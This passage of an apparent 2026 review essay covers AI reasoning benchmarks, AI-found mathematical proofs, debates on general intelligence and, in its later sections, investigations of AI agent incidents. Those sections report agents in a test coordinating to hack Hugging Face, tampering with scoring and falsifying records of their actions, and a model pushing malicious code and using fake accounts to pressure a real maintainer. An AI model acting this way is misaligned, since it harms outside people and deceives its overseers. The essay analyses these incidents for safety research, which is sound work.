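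That shows the models could produce the method, but Tower of Hanoi programs are common in programming textbooks, so the models may have recalled one. The Apple researchers suspected something similar and tried a less familiar puzzle, in which players jump checkers over each other. The models collapsed earlier on this puzzle, even when the prompt contained the method. Because it needs fewer moves, the length of the answer is a weaker explanation for this failure.

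Apple's researchers also used a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there. Six or more pairs can't cross if the boat holds only three people, so some of the models were counted as failing puzzles that have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. The critics were therefore right about the river-crossing test, but the Tower of Hanoi results at least partly support Apple's researchers.

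These puzzles matter less for the systems of 2026, because an agent that knows the method can write the program, run it and read off the moves. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet started in 2019, is harder to get round. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers helps little.

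OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on the first series in December 2024, and 88 percent with much more computing power. It scored about 3 percent on the second series, released three months later, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85 percent on that series by February 2026. The third series, released in March 2026, uses small games whose rules the player has to discover. Leading models scored below 1 percent at its release, but developers have brought out several generations of models since.

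Skeptics can say that Chollet keeps finding tasks that people do easily and models can't. Proponents can answer that models have closed each gap faster than the one before. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles, so a high score partly reflects practice, but solving new puzzles after that practice still takes more than memorizing answers.

### Right most of the time

By late 2026 the best models rarely failed an easy question on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to get a question right on every one of several tries, and get close variants of it right too, the top five averaged 86 percent.

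Given the drop, many of the errors must be lapses on questions that the model can usually answer, or failures on one wording of a question that it answers in another. Suppose a model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly. If it always failed the same three, asking again would leave its score at 97 percent. If it instead had a 3 percent chance of failing each question on every try, it would answer only 86 percent of the questions (0.97⁵) correctly all five times. People have lapses too, but hardly ever on questions this easy. However, a model that had only memorised answers would have done far worse on the variants.

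About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. This fits the international review's finding, early in the year, that models failed at counting objects. The models seem to be weaker at perceiving images than at reasoning about them.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. Which of these matters for safety depends on how the model is used. A hospital needs a system that is right every time, so one that is right 86 percent of the time would be alarming. Someone trying to break into a computer needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and failures have no consequences, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Unreliability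 is therefore a good reason not to put AI in charge of a hospital, but it shouldn't reassure us much about misuse.

### The Riemann hypothesis

An open problem in mathematics is a cleaner test of whether a model can find something new, because there is no known answer to recall. Results in 2025 were modest. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose programs, scores them automatically and returns the best ones to the model to improve. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short for the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

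A project called First Proof set ten research problems and had 30 mathematicians meet at Harvard to grade the answers. Carolyn Johnson's Washington Post article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven of the problems.

The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recommends to beginners a version in which one pretends that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). This predicts 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, so the error is 129, well below 1,000, the square root of a million. The hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one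 counts to. Equivalently, certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line.

AI systems got there in stages:

1. In August, a member of staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but along the way it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros are on the line. The best earlier figure was 41.6 percent.
2. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that none of the zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line. This limits the error in counting primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10²⁴ that is about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis gives about 10¹². Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have unpacked this proof.
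3. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis and of a more general one, which he had found with Claude.

In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He had the idea of combining two quite different methods that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

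He gives one example. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Claude proposed getting the same effect from a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, the chain would have √X links. Alpöge expects this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

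The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

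Mathematicians can know that a proof is right without understanding it. The number theorist Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It still assumes, without explaining them, thirteen intermediate statements that the Lean code proves. Five days after the announcement, people at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to absorb the ideas.

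### Results with less human help

In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. When a ball turns around an axis, most lines through its centre move, but the axis stays where it is, so mathematicians call it an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every rule of a certain kind must leave something like this axis in place. The rules act on infinitely long lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. They must respect addition and scaling, and may not stretch any list by more than a fixed factor. For finite lists with at least two entries, the answer has long been known to be yes.

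The model's five-page paper constructs a rule that leaves nothing in place except the zero list and the whole space, so the answer for infinite lists is no. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version from scratch in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and three independent checkers accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns the right kind of space, which matters because mathematicians found counterexamples in more general spaces decades ago.

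Anthropic and OpenAI also released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, 23 November, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI's proof came a few hours after Anthropic's and had a slightly different bound. The conjecture is about the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both have an enormous number of terms. There is a shortcut for computing the determinant, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that there is none for the permanent.

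OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) puts it at 722 manuscripts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of successes doesn't show how often the models succeed. When OpenAI published ten results in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried a thousand problems at $2,000 each, the success rate would be 1 percent and the total cost would be $2 million. The number of failures matters for judging how reliable the models are, but the ten results would still show that they can find something new.

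Problems also differ greatly in importance, so mathematicians have sorted the open problems in one benchmark by significance, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that paper submissions have doubled in under a year in some areas of mathematics, but that the value of the extra work is hard to judge.

Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up in advance avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody chose the problems for being easy for AI. METR names several such lists, though it calls the rate at which their problems get solved a crude measure. One is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, only one of the seven had been solved before OpenAI's model proved its result on the Navier–Stokes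 equations in September. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November.

### What the skeptics can still say

Earlier in the year, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gave a good answer to the proofs of Erdős problems. It argued that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them, and that the models mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. The first explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians tried to prove, but the second may still be true. Torres relays a number theorist's remark that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human mathematicians also build proofs out of older ones, and if recombination can produce a proof like this, it is much less reassuring that models might be limited to it.

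Lanier's view holds up better than most. He had already said that sifting human knowledge might lead to new scientific theories. Hundreds of people spent several years writing Lean's library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which is the kind of collaboration he wants people to notice.

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and argued that people were misreading it. He makes four main points:

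- A brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and current AI could not have done it alone.
- The proof was 250,000 pages long when written out, and nobody had yet drawn any general lesson or new technique from it.
- It relied on Lean and its library, and most fields have nothing comparable.
- It resembles the chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, a feat of brute force that didn't carry over to much else.

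The point about guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to the invariant subspace problem, where the model found the argument and people checked it, or to the October results that took one prompt each. People chose most of the problems, but the August result about the zeros was not what the staff member had asked for.

Marcus's complaint about the lack of ideas was premature. The much shorter version appeared three days after he wrote, and Alpöge's letter had already described the chain of theta lifts. It is not yet clear whether other mathematicians can use that idea elsewhere.

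Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue also seems flawed. Engineers built that machine for chess, with special chips, and it could do nothing else. Claude is a language model that people also use to write software and answer letters. But a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't make it better at answering letters, so Marcus may still be right that the success won't extend far beyond mathematics.

The argument about checking is the best of the four. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a correct proof on each attempt. After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is about 99 percent, and Lean can identify it. In a field without a checker, the same effort would produce 5,000 plausible answers. About five would be right, but nobody could tell which. A checker also lets developers train a model on millions of problems without paying people to mark the answers. Business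 strategy has no such checker, and in medicine the nearest equivalent is a trial that takes years.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker verifies only what people give it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one.

So these proofs don't show that AI will soon be equally good at running a company. But some fields with quick, reliable checks are dangerous, such as hacking, where a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. METR found that reports marked as involving AI account for most of this year's increase in disclosed security flaws in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL. In Firefox and Microsoft's software, AI accounted for only a small part of the rise, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more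 slowly than the number discovered. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can test conclusively, including parts of AI research. His forecast starts from the same fact about checking as Marcus's reassurance.

### Do the models already have general intelligence?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (a comment in Nature, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They also don't require a system to work like a brain or to surpass people.

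Chen and colleagues judge the models by their accumulated behaviour, as people judge each other. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert work, such as a gold medal at an international olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues wrote that leading models had reached the lower two levels.

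The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably belongs on the highest level, at least within mathematics. Yet in the same month, the best models mostly failed to load a simulated dishwasher and still sometimes missed questions almost anyone can answer. The levels work reasonably well for people, because someone who can do research can nearly always do the easier things, but they work badly for models, because a model's success on the highest level is a poor guide to how it will do on the lower ones.

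Several philosophers objected to Chen and colleagues' article in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismisses the requirement of a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling one's hands counts as a cognitive task, it is one that a system without hands can't do. Chen and colleagues answer that Stephen Hawking lost almost all movement without becoming less intelligent. That seems right about intelligence, but it doesn't explain why their definition should leave out such a large part of what people do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which many people use for something more specific.

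Tim Maudlin raises a more basic objection. In principle, a big enough table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, and a machine that looked up its replies there would behave intelligently without having any intelligence. Nobody could build such a table, because a conversation of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 30 has about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible versions, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. Behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and how strong that evidence is depends on what else we know about how a system produces the behaviour.

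He is right about that, so what researchers find inside the models is relevant. But he also says that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good behaviour can be, which assumes that they are unintelligent. A system far too small to contain the table has to produce its replies in some other way, and the question is whether that way counts as intelligence. As with Searle's room, the answer makes little difference to how dangerous the system is.

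Quattrociocchi and colleagues also want to examine how the answers are produced. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers, a difference that would not have shown up in a test of only clear cases.

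They accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard, and cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as closer to the original. Legg and Hutter score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is how much reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. The definition captures the breadth that Quattrociocchi and colleagues care about. But it sets no minimum score for general intelligence, and nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. So the definition can't show whether today's models have general intelligence.

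The remaining disagreement is about goals. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues accept that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts a task, but deny that intelligence requires more. They compare the models to a version of the oracle at Delphi that answers accurately but only when somebody asks. Such an oracle would be much less of a threat than an agent. But the same models also run as agents for days at a time, and may then have to choose many intermediate aims that no user gave them.

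## Do AI agents pursue goals? The incidents of 2026 and how they are read

Many skeptics would say that software has no goals, so an AI agent can't turn on anyone. To find out whether they are right, we need a definition of "goal" that doesn't assume a mind.

The psychologist William James suggested a test for goals in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo moves towards Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way. In this sense, a system has a goal if it changes its route when blocked and keeps heading for the same outcome. Pinker, who doubts that machines will want power, explains purpose in a similar way, as control guided by the gap between the current state and a goal state.

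Goals of this kind come in degrees. A thermostat barely has one, because it can only switch the heating on or off. A chess program has one, but only on the board. The definition also gives us a way to find out what a system's goal is. Cancelling a French exam will stop a student from studying if she only wants to pass, but not if she wants to learn the language.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

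In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

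The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one assigned flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other method. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On 8 July, one with an impossible task found that it could leave messages where others would see them. Over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their efforts went roughly like this:

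1. The permitted method didn't work, so they looked for another way to get the flags. Within hours they had worked out what the flags must be.
2. From a paper about the benchmark, they concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the flag in the wrong way. They therefore tried to alter the target programs, the records of their own actions and the scoring.
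3. They didn't know how the scorer worked, so they searched for information about it. On 11 July the search took them into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI never had anyone read the transcripts for this purpose, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had on the first night.

By James's standard, these agents had a goal. They could not do what OpenAI wanted on the impossible tasks, and they tried one method after another to appear to have done it. About 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

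Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One went ahead anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of some data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

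### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in a test where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

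In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Other models took such actions much less often in the same evaluation. AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs. They occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, but in only 1 of the other models' 79 runs. If all the models had been equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

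AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, calls it uncertain whether Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore replayed the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. When the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, as AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Yet when they asked the model directly, it often said that such an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

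If Mythos 5 attacked because it took the target for a simulation, telling it the target was real should have helped. Perhaps it didn't believe the researchers, and in the replay it would have been right not to, because the target there was simulated. Or perhaps the talk of simulation was an excuse that had little to do with what it did. Whichever explanation is right, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even if the model says it is only in a test.

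Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

### A warning, a badly set task or a story

Proponents see instrumental convergence in these incidents. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The 66 agents in 100 that sought infrastructure or credentials fit this reading well, since both are useful for almost any task. But instrumental convergence is a claim about systems with very different goals, and these agents were all trying to pass the same benchmark. The incident therefore shows agents gathering resources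 as a means to another goal, but not how general that tendency is.

Some of the agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, to get information for the others. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In Omohundro's argument, survival is only a means, so an agent should stop if that does more for its goal. This behaviour is therefore compatible with the theory, but it is evidence against the view that the agents valued survival for its own sake.

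The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI systems can have complex goals over long periods, and that this brings new risks. But he calls these goals short-sighted and pre-programmed, and says the systems have no stake in their own continuation. Evolved creatures, by contrast, have goals that carry over from one situation to another and that they defend against interference. The Hugging Face agents' goals do seem short-sighted, but it is more doubtful that they were pre-programmed. No one told the agents to help one another cheat, although one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings.

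Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, goes further than Boudry. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of AI systems coming alive and wiping out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He considers agents different, and thinks people should worry about cybersecurity and product liability.

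Kaplan had given his view of the Hugging Face attack in July, the day after it made the news. His Persuasion essay, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, argues that computers have no goals apart from their instructions. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and told its program to look for advanced ways of breaking in. Kaplan says that once the program got out, it finished its task and reported the results rather than starting a project of its own.

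The investigators' findings a month later support about half of this. Nearly everything the agents did was connected with passing the test, and none of it looks like an attempt to gain freedom. But their instructions were to use only one flaw, so the attack was not what OpenAI had asked for. Most of the main coordinators never finished because their runs stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably ended by an outside process. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain false records of what an agent did. These were small trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer, and the agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

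Kaplan calls any failure to carry out people's intentions a bug. Proponents can accept the word, but an ordinary bug does the same wrong thing every time, while these agents tried another method whenever one was blocked. If such a system has the wrong objective, fixing one fault at a time may not be enough.

Others blame the testers. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, AISI had left internet access on, and earlier tests at Anthropic and Meta were connected by accident. The common failure, he says, "was that they weren't being monitored". This is surely right, but it is compatible with the proponents' explanation, because the testers can be at fault for leaving the agents unmonitored and it still matters how dangerous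 those agents are.

Archer (2026) offers a more philosophical reading in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford. Like Pinker, they see a contradiction in an AI that could overpower everyone but would carry out an absurd command to the letter. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice that its plan had stopped making sense and question it. In their view, language models can't do this because the models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the text has begun. They conclude that the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence.

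Some of the Hugging Face agents did seem to question the plan, and at least one dropped it. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a moment of doubt is a standard part of such stories. But if they hold that no behaviour could count as real questioning, they are making a claim about what reflection is, as Noë does, and that claim can't be used to predict what agents will do. Their reading is also compatible with agents having goals in James's sense, since a model that continues a story about a determined burglar well enough will try the window when it finds the door locked.

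### Lessons from the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, had already warned against reading too much into a machine's behaviour. They compared research on AI "scheming", meaning the secret and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described behaviour in terms that assumed a human-like mind.

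The best-known ape study shows how this can go wrong. The psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team taught a chimpanzee called Nim more than 100 signs, and Nim seemed to combine them into sentences. When Terrace reviewed the videotapes, he saw that Nim was often copying signs his teacher had just made. Nim's longer strings mostly repeated the same few signs and added no meaning. Terrace had hoped to show that an ape could make a sentence, but he concluded that Nim could not.

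The 2026 investigations rely much less on anecdotes. AISI reported both the number of runs that went wrong and the total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems without permission. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access, so 481 million is too large a denominator for the rate. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases. Still, a count with a known denominator is much better evidence than a collection of striking stories. The targets were also real, and nobody had written a scenario to tempt the models into attacking them, unlike in the well-known experiments where models resorted to blackmail.

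The evidence is weaker on controls. AISI's replays included a control, because the researchers changed what they told the model about its target and compared the results. The Hugging Face investigation had no equivalent. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI started, so their data can't show how the rest behaved. They also couldn't run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

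Terrace found his mistake by watching the tapes himself. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as routine work. They didn't have time to check the counts of motives carefully. Those counts also depend on the reasons the agents wrote down, and AISI's replays suggest that a model's written reasons can be a poor guide to why it acts.

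Wijk and colleagues also use loaded words such as "excitement", "altruism" and "volunteer", though many of these terms echo the agents' own messages. They could instead say that some agents ran tests likely to end their runs and sent the results to others. That description makes no claim about feelings, and a security officer would find it just as worrying.

### Telling the readings apart

The readings do predict different things, provided that each one says in advance what would change the behaviour. Suppose researchers take a situation in which agents often break the rules and alter one feature at a time:

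| Change to the test | If agents pursue a passing score | If they follow a badly worded task | If they continue a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits more clearly | Small drop | Large drop | Depends on the story |
| Make sure that breaking in can't affect the score | Large drop | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the hacking scenario with dull office work | Little change | Little change | Large drop |

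The evidence on the first change suggests that bad wording is not the whole explanation. The Hugging Face agents had a clear rule and spent days trying to look as if they had followed it. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real outsider made no difference.

There are only hints about the second. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. One of the leading coordinators seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when it found no link to the programs it had to break into, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. As for the third, all these incidents happened in hacking tests, where a model would be expected to write like a hacker. If agents broke into systems while booking travel, it would be much harder to explain them as characters in a story.

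The most useful control would give a group of agents the same impossible task and the same opportunities, but tell them their score was already final. If they attacked as often as the others, the attacks could not be aimed at improving the score. If 21 percent of ordinary runs go wrong, as with Mythos 5, researchers would need about 190 runs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to half that rate. The agents would also have to believe that the score was final, which will be difficult to achieve with models that often suspect they are being tested.

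Training records could help too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants outside researchers to answer, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour. AISI has some indirect evidence that training matters. In one of its analyses, every model sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, but the more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than the others. AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. That is mildly encouraging because developers can change the training, but it also means that a more capable model won't behave better just because it understands more.

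## Does talking about machines as minds distort the debate?

Critics of the AI risk debate object to its language as well as its claims. They say words like "thinks" and "wants" lead people to attribute too much to machines, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, and that the story of AI risk benefits the companies that tell it. Even if all of this were true, the danger could still be real, but many people would have weaker reasons to believe in it than they think.

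### From ELIZA to role play

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If someone typed "I am unhappy about my job", it could respond with "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He was shocked at how quickly normal people came to believe that the program understood them. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

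People see minds in things on very little evidence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched simple shapes move and described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Fluent language is a much stronger cue, because until recently only people could keep up a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues call the impression of a mind behind the language "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

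In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the ability one hopes it has. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

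Today's models would pass much of McDermott's test, since a program that proved a famous theorem would still be impressive if it were called G0034. The names for what happens inside them are more doubtful. Freire and colleagues report that Subbarao Kambhampati and others want researchers to call the text a model writes before its answer "intermediate computations" rather than "thoughts". The worry has some basis. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, not the one it had used.

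Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has sought a middle way. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make the models seem more human than they are, and advises people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. But avoiding such words entirely makes prose clumsy. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) therefore suggests describing a chatbot as playing a character. In this description, the character can have beliefs and wishes, while the model only produces what such a character would probably write.

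They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot may not have picked anything, and may only be giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This would surprise anyone who believed the chatbot "was thinking of a teapot", but not someone who thought of it as playing a person with an object in mind. The chatbot could avoid the problem by recording an object in hidden notes.

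Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had only been pretrained, and said it was unclear how well the role-play description would apply after reinforcement learning. They also did not think role play made the systems safe, because a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under threat if it can send email or use a bank account. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that the role-play framing lets people use human words "with a degree of impunity". That seems right for describing conversations, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to worry about an agent.

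### What happens when researchers change the words

Mental language about AI is certainly becoming more common in research. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured it by blanking out the name of a system in a sentence and having a language model fill the gap. If "he" or "she" fits better than "it", the sentence treats the system as a person. The score is

A = ln(P(human pronoun) / P(nonhuman pronoun)).

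Suppose the sentence is "The model struggles with long words". If the language model gives human pronouns a probability of 0.3 and nonhuman ones 0.1, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. "The model's performance is poor on long words" would score lower.

Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics, and of about 55,000 in computational linguistics. Average scores rose in both collections between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng reported that the share of language-model abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero on the same measure rose from just over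 40 percent in January 2023 to 48 percent in December 2024.

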